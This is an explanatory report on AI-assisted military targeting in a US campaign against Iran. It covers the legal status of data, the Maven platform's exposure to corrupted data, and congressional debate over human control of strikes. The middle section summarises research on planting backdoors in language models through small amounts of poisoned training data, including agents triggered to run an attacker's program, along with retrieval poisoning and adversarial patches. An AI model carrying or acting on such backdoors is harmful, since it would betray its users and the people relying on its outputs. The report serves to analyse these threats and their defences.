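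This problem is less serious in some cases. Iran can see when an expensive American bomb hits a decoy. Anyone can also ask a public chatbot about the warehouse and see whether it repeats the false story. But the chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a classified system using other records would produce. A false story that has spread widely enough for a chatbot to repeat is also easier for an American analyst to find and debunk.

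An intruder who can alter an enemy's records can usually read them too, and altering them risks revealing the intrusion. The cases in Anthropic's report suggest that spies value their access. For example, a Russian group that took over Ukrainian officials' WhatsApp accounts suppressed the read receipts so that the victims would not notice, then copied their conversations. An intelligence service might give up such access to save an important site just before a battle, but probably not routinely.

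Many defences against corrupted data also protect against ordinary mistakes. In a study of US Air Force logistics, RAND argues that errors in supply data are inevitable and that operations should withstand them whether they arise by chance or from a cyberattack. A fresh look at the Minab building, for example, would have exposed the mistake whoever had caused it. But an attacker can deliberately target the records nobody checks. One who knew that CENTCOM rarely reviewed old files on buildings would put false data there.

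The third of the four steps is the weakest. Corrupting data may well become a useful addition to hiding and fighting, but it is unlikely to replace either. It is most likely to succeed against information that few sensors can check, such as who uses a building, and against staff who have little time. The opening days of the Iran campaign, with their long target lists and very few reviewers, came close to those conditions.

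Global Security Review's *Quiet Warfare* argues that deterrence weakens if rivals come to believe they can easily manipulate AI in the American defence industry. That gives the Pentagon a reason to fix such weaknesses but also to avoid discussing them, which makes the threat hard for outsiders to measure.

### Whether data counts as an object

The law of armed conflict protects civilian "objects". Under the 1977 protocol, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary describes an object as something visible and tangible, which a computer record is not.

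The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data is not an object under existing law. Israel has taken the same position. On this view, deleting a civilian database is not in itself an attack on a civilian object, although it may become an attack if it injures people or stops equipment from working. Supporters can point to the ordinary meaning of "object". They also worry that a broader reading would forbid minor interference with data, which states have long regarded as lawful.

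A minority of the Tallinn experts thought that some data should count as an object because losing it can do severe harm. France regards civilian content such as bank and medical data as protected. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection. This seems the better argument for essential records, because it would be strange for the law to forbid an army from burning land records but allow it to erase the same records from a server.

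The United States has apparently not said clearly whether data alone is an object. Under its law-of-war manual, cyber operations that fall short of an attack must not be directed at civilians or civilian objects unless the operations are militarily necessary. This rule offers some protection, but it gives commanders broad discretion over what is necessary and still depends on what counts as an object.

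Even if data counts as an object, an attack on it could be lawful, because a civilian object can lose its protection through military use. If Iran was tracking American soldiers with a broker's location data, the United States could argue that the dataset had become a lawful target. It would still have to weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians who relied on the same data. This duty of proportionality might not arise if data is not an object, so treating data as one protects civilians mainly by requiring an attacker to consider them.

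It is also debatable whether falsifying a record counts as an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence. Deleting a file resembles destroying an object, but changing one digit leaves the file in place and may do more damage, because people will go on relying on it. Lawyers who look at the effects can still treat the change as an attack if it foreseeably kills someone, but slower, more diffuse harm is difficult to fit into the definition.

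Data centres raise fewer difficulties because the buildings are clearly objects. It is harder to determine whether military use has made a particular building a lawful target, because an outsider may be unable to tell whose programs run on which machines. Governments can themselves weaken the case for protecting a centre by stressing its military value, as the Trump administration did when defending Elon Musk's.

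### Hospital, traffic and population records

An army might want to corrupt hospital records because they reveal its casualties, or because an enemy treats the hospital's location and status as evidence. Changing a patient's recorded blood group or drug allergies could kill them, and would count as an attack on that person whatever the legal status of data. The law also gives medical services special protection, which the Tallinn Manual extends to the data that hospitals need to operate. Even a change that injured nobody could force doctors to repeat tests and work from paper.

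Traffic data can show where a convoy is moving. An army that faked a traffic jam in the data to hide its convoy might only delay some commuters, but it might also send an ambulance down a blocked road. Interfering with the traffic lights would be much more dangerous. The law is less settled here than in the hospital case, since delay alone is usually not an attack. Legality may depend on whether the planners could have foreseen that someone would be hurt.

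Population records may be the most exposed. People need them to prove who they are, collect benefits, receive aid and trace missing relatives after a war. Corrupting a register could harm a very large number of people without directly injuring anyone or damaging a computer, and on the narrower reading of the law this might not be an attack. Intruders can reach such records. According to Anthropic, the Russian group that copied Ukrainian officials' messages also took over the main account server of a North African government agency and extracted more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic does not report that the group changed any of them.

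During the war, Israel reportedly broke into a popular Iranian prayer app and sent notifications urging soldiers to defect, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Axios also says pro-Iranian hackers claimed to have breached the system that manages Jordan's wheat silos. They claimed only a breach, but a false figure for the wheat in store could lead to shortages or panic buying. Recorded Future describes a malicious copy of the Israeli app that warns people of incoming missiles. If people stop trusting such warnings, some may ignore a real one.

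The law allows armed forces to deceive each other with ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Iran could therefore falsify a convoy's route, and the United States could plant false data on ship movements as long as it did not break other rules, for instance by endangering merchant shipping. But registering a missile warehouse as a clinic would abuse the protection of medical sites. It would become perfidy, which is forbidden, if fighters used that false status to kill, injure or capture their enemies.

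An army could also alter its enemy's target file so that a school appeared to be a barracks, hoping that the enemy would bomb it and take the blame. No rule directly addresses this. Whoever falsified the file would have deliberately caused the deaths, and a court could plausibly treat the change as the start of an attack on civilians. The side that dropped the bomb would still have had a duty to verify the target, although it could more easily defend relying on a record that looked sound. To assign responsibility, investigators would need a reliable log of who changed the file and when, but an intruder able to alter the file might also be able to alter the log.

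## What experiments and past wars show about corrupted data

An enemy could get false data into a platform like Maven in three ways: by poisoning its models' training data, by placing false objects or signals in front of its sensors, or by altering the records and public sources it draws on. Researchers have made versions of all three work against civilian software, but it is much less certain that they would work as well against an army in wartime.

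### Which parts of Maven are exposed

Poisoned training data would affect the recognition models that draw the yellow boxes and the language models that answer analysts' questions. A poisoned model might behave normally until its input contained a trigger the attacker had chosen, such as a phrase or a marking on a vehicle. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss it, because they rarely contain the trigger. Engineers would have a better chance of finding it by tracing where the training data came from or comparing the model with one trained on different data.

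Decoys, disguises and spoofed (counterfeit) signals make sensor data misleading, which can fool both the recognition models and the analysts. The best sign of deception is usually a mismatch between readings from different sensors. A plywood launcher may look right in a photograph but give off no heat, and a ship's false position signal will not match its location on radar. Watching a suspected decoy for longer also helps, because few decoys have crews moving around them.

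Altered records in a database would mislead planners who take targets from it and distort the output of any language model that searches it. An access log, an older copy of the file or a new look at the site could expose the change. When an attacker floods public sources instead, a shared origin for dozens of apparently separate pages may reveal the attack.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known experiment on poisoned training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Larger models got more training text, and the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training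 text to test whether a trigger phrase would make the finished models produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the refusal training, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

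The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is harmless, and an analyst would notice it immediately. An enemy who wanted to protect a warehouse would need the model to give a believable wrong answer about it. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

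In a follow-up published in October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed some of this. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used to train three small models, then used clean data for the later training. The finished models were agents that carried out commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program, which is far more dangerous than producing gibberish.

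The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's own request, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every request were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8 percent per attempt would produce the 92.7 percent figure. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's figure was only 10.5 percent.

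Poisoning 0.1 percent of the text also meant planting about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. The attack sometimes worked with one two-hundredth as many tokens, which is close to Souly's amount. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard tests. The Pentagon's tests for approving a language model would therefore be unlikely to find this kind of backdoor unless a test prompt contained the trigger.

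Training data is also hard to inspect for backdoors. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples apparently helped the model learn which feature was the trigger. The effect also appeared in an image classifier. A reviewer who checks examples one at a time could therefore approve a dataset that is dangerous as a whole.

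An attacker still has to get corrupted material into a model's training data, which can be cheap when the data is public. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 percent of a well-known collection of 400 million web images, or 40,000 images. Maven's recognition models are probably harder to reach because they presumably learn mostly from the military's own labelled images, although developers often start with a model trained on public ones. The language models are more exposed because they learn from the open web. No public evidence suggests that any model in Maven has a backdoor.

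### Printed patches on toy cars and real ones

An enemy who cannot reach the training data can try to fool the finished model. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, designed by computer, that makes a recognition model overlook or misidentify an object. In digital tests, researchers paste the pattern into existing pictures, so ink, glare and distance don't interfere with it.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) is the most careful recent test of whether this works on printed objects. The researchers measured which colours their printer could produce and designed patches for vehicle roofs using only those colours. In a simulated city, the patches had little effect on four detectors, which are models that draw boxes around objects. The patches did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary printed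 design of the same size. Some models that label every pixel of an image were much easier to fool.

The researchers then tested the patches outside the simulation. They stuck printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above, with and without the patch, indoors and on a driveway. In the 21 pairs of photographs taken at suitable scaled distances, the patch never hid the vehicle. They calculated that the true success rate was probably no higher than 13.3 percent. That limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one test, the limit rises to about 35 percent. The patch's only success came at a closer distance, outside the range they had set for the test.

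Other physical tests have gone better for the attacker. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 scale car fooled three families of detectors between 66 and 73 percent of the time. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that patterned clothing still helped hide the wearer outdoors when a real drone filmed it. Camouflage and clothing cover much more of the target than a roof patch does, which may explain part of the difference.

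The most useful figures for full-size cars come from an older paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from above. The detector's average confidence fell by between a quarter and about four-fifths, depending on the car, the light and where the patch was. A detector may still mark a car when its confidence is lower, so the drop does not necessarily mean it missed the cars. Woo and Lee (2026) present the same outdoor results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, so their paper does not add a second field test.

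All these attackers could also design their patterns using a copy of a detector, which Iran would probably lack. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised sea drones, patches on the hull hid 18 to 23 percent of the vessels from detectors that the attacker could study in full, but only 5 to 8 percent from a different kind of model that the attacker had not seen. The patches never made a hostile vessel look like a harmless one.

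On this evidence, printed patches are a poor way to hide a missile launcher from American aircraft. A shed would hide it more reliably, from people as well as software. An analyst can still recognise a lorry with a patch on its roof, so patches are a greater danger if nobody looks at footage in which the software has found nothing.

### The sensors in Laos

People deceived military sensors long before recognition models existed. The CIA's *Communist Defense Aerial Surveillance*, an article about the Vietnam War, lists concealment, camouflage and dummy decoys among the methods used against American aircraft over North Vietnam and Laos. The closest parallel to Maven from that war was the Igloo White programme.

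North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. US aircraft dropped sensors along the trail that detected engine noise or the vibration of passing lorries and sent radio signals to a computer centre in Thailand. Analysts there estimated where a convoy was heading, and aircraft bombed that position. The sensors were part of a larger barrier that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, expected to cost about $1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*.

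The system had trouble even when nobody was trying to fool it. flyingpenguin's *USAF Operation Igloo White*, a blog post that quotes Air Force Magazine, says analysts struggled to tell lorries and people from false alarms caused by wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, "especially frogs". Another American device, the "people sniffer", detected the chemicals in sweat and urine.

Histories of the war commonly say that people on the ground took advantage of this. They reportedly played recordings of lorry engines near the microphones and hung up containers of urine to set off the chemical sensors, so that American aircraft bombed empty jungle. The stories fit what the sensors could and could not detect, but they are mostly anecdotes, and it is hard to say how many bombs were wasted this way.

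The sensors were easy to fool because they detected only noise, vibration or a smell, from which analysts inferred the presence of lorries. An enemy could imitate any one of these signs for almost nothing. Phone location data has the same weakness today, since it shows only where a phone is. Imitating several signs at once was harder, so the Americans sometimes checked their equipment by comparing different kinds of sensors. In one trial they placed new engine detectors over existing strings of proven sensors, and about 80 percent of the new detectors' activations matched detections by the older ones.

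### Decoys and spoofing in the Iran war

The best-documented use of decoys in the Iran war is by US forces, who used them to deceive Iran's sensors, not Maven. In September 2026, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) reported in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* that wreckage gave the clearest evidence yet of US forces using the ADM-160 against Iran. The ADM-160 is a small pilotless aircraft that imitates a larger one on radar. It can draw fire away from real aircraft or tempt air defence crews into switching on their radars and revealing their positions.

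The evidence for successful Iranian decoys is much weaker. On 28 July, a few days after Trump paused the strikes around Hormuz, Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) said that American strike footage showed attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Press TV is Iranian state media and had a strong motive to make the strikes look futile. Cooper's reported statement that his forces had mostly exhausted their targets in the area gives the claim some support. But an abandoned boat is not necessarily a decoy, and a video of an explosion does not show whether the target came from a recognition model, an analyst or an old list. Commanders may also knowingly bomb a suspected decoy, because sparing a real launcher could be worse than hitting a fake one.

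Spoofed signals are even harder to interpret, because a false position signal can put a tanker in the wrong place on a public shipping map without anyone at CENTCOM believing it.

No public evidence shows that a decoy, a spoofed signal or any other false data deceived Maven during the war. This does not prove that it never happened, because CENTCOM would have good reason to keep a successful deception secret and might not have noticed one.

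### Planted documents and invented satellite pictures

Altering what a model looks up can take far fewer documents than altering what it learns. The survey mentioned above cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question steered a model's answers more than 90 percent of the time. The model searched a collection of documents before answering, much as Palantir's platform finds records and passes them to a language model. The attacker has to know roughly what the user will ask, but a question such as "What is this building used for?" is easy to predict.

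The difficulty is getting the five documents into the collection. On a classified network, this would normally require an intruder, an insider or an outside feed that the network already accepts. The attack is also easier to trace than a backdoor hidden in a model's billions of parameters, because a planted document stays in the collection, where an analyst can open it and investigate who wrote it.

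*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) suggests that a country could slip synthetic satellite images into an opponent's image supply. The paper presents this as a near-future possibility and does not report a case. Researchers have already generated such images from real map data, which helps the images look geographically correct. A picture from the military's own satellite would quickly expose a fake, so the risk is greater for places that only a commercial supplier has photographed recently.

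### Two sources, or one source twice

The usual protection against corrupted data is to require a second source, but this does little unless the two sources are independent.

Suppose staff are considering 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are military and 900 are civilian. A source correctly identifies a military building 90 percent of the time and wrongly labels a civilian building as military 5 percent of the time. If staff rely on it alone, they will propose 90 real targets and 45 civilian buildings, so a third of the buildings on their list will be civilian.

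If they also require a second, independent source with the same accuracy to agree, the chance that both are wrong about the same civilian building is 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. That leaves about two civilian buildings on the list. But if the second source relies on the same record as the first, the two will always agree, and all 45 will stay on the list.

| Rule for proposing a target | Military buildings proposed | Civilian buildings proposed | Share of list that is wrong |
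|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 90 | 45 | 33 percent |
| Two independent sources agree | 81 | about 2 | about 3 percent |
| Two sources that copy one record agree | 90 | 45 | 33 percent |

The copied record may do more harm than a single source, because staff will think they have confirmed every target. Even a little copying removes much of the benefit of using several sources. If a fifth of each source's errors about civilian buildings come from a shared record and the rest are independent, about ten civilian buildings will reach the list, compared with two if all the errors were independent.

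Even when the rule works, staff miss 19 of the 100 military buildings instead of 10, because either source can now block a target. An enemy could exploit this by falsifying just one source to protect his own warehouse, whereas he would have to falsify both to make the Americans bomb a particular civilian building. A sensible rule would therefore have staff look again when the sources disagree, rather than drop the target.

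### Defences and the time they take

In May 2025 the National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems (NSA, 2025). The guidance is for organisations in general, not for targeting staffs. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it was built on. Drift can happen without any enemy action. The recognition models that failed in snow and jungle had a similar problem.

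The NSA's guidelines recommend tracking where data came from, using digital signatures to verify changes and keeping data on trusted infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025). A digital signature is a code that stops matching if anyone alters the file. Computers can check one in a fraction of a second, so this hardly slows a strike. It takes more work beforehand to persuade allies and commercial suppliers to sign their data and to decide what to do with old records that have no documented history.

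Signatures protect against tampering but not against mistakes. The record that listed the Minab school as part of a military base could have carried a valid signature, since nobody is known to have altered it. A history of each record's origin would be more useful in such a case if it included the date when someone last checked the site. Staff could also use it to see when two feeds come from the same source, which they must know to apply the two-source rule.

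Cross-checking catches some of what signatures miss. *When appearance and motion disagree* tests a method that compares a vessel's appearance with its movement, which would flag a supposed fishing boat racing towards a warship. Woo and Lee suggest looking for strange patterns on vehicles and for objects that flicker in and out of detection between video frames. Software can make these comparisons quickly, but people have to investigate the alarms.

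The standard tests that Hu and colleagues ran did not reveal the backdoor, but other tests might. Engineers can try unusual inputs, compare models from different suppliers and repeat the tests whenever a model changes. Repeating the tests each time makes it harder to retrain recognition models overnight, a practice that helped in Ukraine. A commander may have to choose between a model trained on yesterday's images and one that engineers have had a week to examine.

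Human review takes the most time. US forces struck an average of about 237 deliberate targets a day during the campaign. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes checking each target against fresh images and confirming where its file came from, the work would take about 59 hours a day, or five people working 12-hour shifts. That is a small staff for a headquarters running a war. Reviewers should also watch a random sample of footage in which the software found nothing, since a vehicle hidden by a patch or a backdoor would be in that footage.

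For the dynamic targets, about 105 a day, the delay matters more than the labour. Shanahan said that approving such a target can take under ten minutes, so a ten-minute check would at least double the time. A launcher might fire before the check was finished. Commanders could reasonably accept a quicker check for a launcher that is preparing to fire and require the full check for a building, which cannot move.

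## The September 2026 hearing in Congress on human control of AI-assisted strikes

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that a person's approval of a strike may be very weak evidence of human control if software recommended the target and the person had only minutes to object. The commission is a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but has no power over legislation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the official page for the hearing, lists five witnesses, none from the Pentagon. Members therefore heard a case against current practice but could not question anyone who had approved strikes on Iran.

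### What the witnesses argued

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One person may supervise several AI systems at once, and to prevent harm that person has to notice a wrong recommendation and step in before the weapon lands. Mysyshyn argued that the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

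Her example was Ukraine, where she said AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes. That doesn't show how much checking was lost, but her main point holds without the example, because pressing the button shows only that someone agreed, and a person can agree without knowing anything about the target.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI compresses the kill chain, it becomes difficult to determine afterwards whether meaningful human discernment took place before a strike. A time stamp on the approval would not be enough to show that it did.

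Such worries have led more than 200 groups and advocates to call on companies and states to stop providing AI for kill chains. The commission placed their appeal, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), in the hearing record. According to CounterVortex's *Civil society call to end AI in warfare*, the signatories believe a "human in the loop" risks becoming a rubber stamp. Klasing's argument at the hearing does not by itself justify a complete halt. If investigators cannot tell whether an officer examined a target, the Pentagon could start by keeping better records.

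Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate had focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Statistical systems can give very different answers after a small change in their input. For example, a recognition model might label a lorry correctly at noon but miss it when the shadows are longer. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that nobody can reliably predict how trained software will behave in conditions unlike its training data.

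Chapa's first question usefully separates Maven's recognition and language models, which rely on statistical inference, from its map and target database, which mostly do not. But the school in Minab was on the strike list because of an outdated database entry, so a review that looked only for statistical failures would probably have missed the error. An audit would cover both statistical and database errors. Chapa also asked for more AI education across the military, with special training for people who work on targeting.

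### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have tested the claim that people fail to catch a computer's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded to the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

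The first result more closely resembles what happened at Minab, where some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence and it did not. The second is closer to what Mysyshyn described. As a hypothetical example, if 50 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, reviewers who followed bad advice as often as those students did would approve about 33 of them.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner, 2024) describes experiments closer to a targeting decision. Participants saw ambiguous images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their choice about 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in another, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to 50 percent. They had seen the images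 only briefly, so they had some reason to defer to a robot they believed competent. An analyst with an hour of drone video has much better grounds for disagreeing with a machine.

Training may not reduce over-reliance on AI at first. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers behave the same way, an eight-hour course on Maven could make some of them more trusting of it.

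None of these experiments used Maven or professional targeting staff, who may do better than the students and members of the public tested, or worse when they are tired and in a hurry. The experiments are good evidence that a human check can fail badly, but they cannot provide an error rate for CENTCOM.

### Directive 3000.09 and the "AI-first" strategy

US policy on human control rests mainly on Directive 3000.09. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but it sets no minimum time or amount of evidence. The hearing record includes an August New York Times report about a drone that killed three Ukrainians while AI alone guided it. An American weapon of that kind would clearly fall under the directive.

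It is harder to say whether Maven is a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive. The definition includes weapons that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, as long as a person selects which ones to engage. That sounds much like Maven, and a lawyer could argue that software connected to an aircraft and its bombs becomes part of the weapon system. But Maven serves many headquarters and weapons and also tracks supplies, so it is more natural to treat it as a separate planning tool.

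Congress appears to read the directive the narrower way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee proposal to extend the policy to AI that supports operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this would be a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover such software.

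Commanders who use Maven must still follow the law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets, but no comparable rule governs how a person must supervise the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly require real human control even over AI-enabled weapons that select and attack people.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, released on 12 January 2026, instead calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and for the department to redesign its workflows and operational concepts around current AI. A 2023 strategy had already listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims. Stanley told Congress in May that his office had launched seven fast-moving projects under the 2026 strategy, including work on semi-autonomous drone swarms.

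The strategy and the directive do not formally conflict, because an office can redesign its work around AI and still have a person approve each strike. But in practice the strategy changes all the steps before that approval, and the directive mostly does not address those steps.

The Pentagon also had few people to supervise the change. In 2022 it assigned one office to oversee its responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the month the war began, that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which reports findings by the Government Accountability Office.

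### Conditions that someone could check

The common phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to test. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) asks how much time, information and independence operators need before their involvement works as a safeguard. Those questions, together with Klasing's and Chapa's concern about what an investigator can reconstruct, suggest four conditions that an inspector with access to Maven's logs could check.

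| Condition | What an inspector would look for | Public evidence from Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent examining each target before approval | No measurements published |
| Independent information | A recent source that does not derive from the original target file | Missing at Minab |
| Authority to refuse | Written rules on who may stop a target, and cases where someone did | Rules secret, no cases published |
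| Record of refusals | Number of refusals, with reasons | No figures published |

None of the four is publicly known to have been met across the campaign. Outsiders have only averages and Jack Shanahan's rough estimate for dynamic targets to show how long decisions took. An inspector could compare the time staff took with the difficulty of the target. This would be better than a fixed minimum, because a launcher about to fire needs a quicker decision than a building.

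Planners lacked independent information for at least one target, Minab, where they relied on an old file. Other targets may have had several good sources, but the Pentagon has not reported how many did.

Officers presumably had formal authority to refuse. Commanders can decline to approve a strike, and American soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders. It is less clear whether a junior analyst could stop a target on a busy night. CNN reported that officials bypassed warnings that the target list needed fresh vetting, which suggests that an objection could have no effect.

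The record of refusals would be the easiest condition to meet, because Maven already logs when analysts confirm or reject a label. Suppose tests show that about 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong. Staff who review 1,000 proposals should then refuse around 50, plus any that fail for legal or military reasons. If they refuse only two, the review is probably a formality. But a high number would not prove that the review worked, since staff could be rejecting good targets and approving bad ones.

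A better test would put known mistakes in front of reviewers and count how many they catch. Airport security services do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags. The Pentagon could do the same in a training copy of Maven, where a false target could not be sent to a bomber.

In *Questions for Congress* (2026), Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A good first question would be how many targets staff refused in Iran. An official could not easily answer it with a general assurance, and the total alone would reveal little to an enemy.

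### The Pentagon's reply

Mysyshyn accepted that a person gives the final approval and asked what that person knows. Admiral Cooper's answer, that humans always make the final decisions, does not address her question.

The Pentagon's stronger argument is that software gives people better information. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can search large datasets faster "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", and that his office builds tools to "amplify human judgment". He also said that AI agents on the department's general portal were giving staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Software that detects a civilian sooner than a tired analyst would could save lives. However, Stanley's statement contains no figures on accuracy or civilian harm in Iran, so it does not show that Maven helped there.

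Clark said an advantage of the older process was that it involved many planners with different expertise, who acted as checks on each other. AI may take the same factors into account, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight by Congress but worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. That is a fair concern about any rule that names a particular technique, though it applies less to a rule that requires a log.

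Some officers object that careful review would be too slow in a larger war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports David Deptula's view that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful against China. In such a war, an hour's delay might lead to the loss of a ship. The argument is weaker for Iran, where most were deliberate targets.

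In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Dan Summers (2026) accepts that existing oversight cannot keep up, but argues that Western governments should redesign it and agree now which judgements must stay human. He describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still drive away an ally or turn a town against the troops who depend on it. No rule settles whether forces should strike, so that judgement is a strong candidate to stay human.

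Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, cares more about whether somebody checks strike decisions than about whether a person or a machine makes them. This emphasis is useful because it includes checks after a strike, when a review can keep a mistake from being repeated. But checking requires reviewers, and the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm staff before the war. According to the magazine's article, the administration also wants to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence but needs Congress to repeal the law that requires it.

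### Bills in the Senate and the 2027 defence bill

Congress had begun to act before the hearing. In May and June, senators introduced six bills on military AI. Just Security's comparison found that nearly all of them required some form of human control but none fully defined it. Several contain ideas that could be turned into checks:

- Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. A waiver would require evidence that the system makes no more errors than trained operators.
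- Adam Schiff's would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and require testing with a realistic civilian presence.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review.
- Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions.

Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton also proposed a study of how AI affects the skills and performance of military personnel. The study could produce the evidence on automation bias among soldiers that the published experiments lack.

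Some of these ideas went into the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly had added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee had approved the wider package.

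Section 1647 of the Senate version would apply to military AI used in targeting as well as to autonomous weapons, so it would probably cover Maven. It would require training in how to question or override the software, testing in realistic conditions, and a repository of failures. It also defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force. This definition suits a drone about to fire better than a database. The officer who approved the Minab strike could presumably have cancelled it, but had no reason to if the target's database entry described a military compound.

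The House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Just Security's account of the bill, written shortly before the vote, includes the proposal to revise Directive 3000.09 that Representative Sara Jacobs had championed. Earlier in the year, in remarks carried by Newswav, Jacobs called for a guarantee that "a human is in the loop" in every lethal decision. Her provision covers more than that, including audit trails, testing and rules for human intervention. It would leave the Pentagon to write the details, which is probably sensible because the software changes every few months, but the department could then set itself an easy standard.

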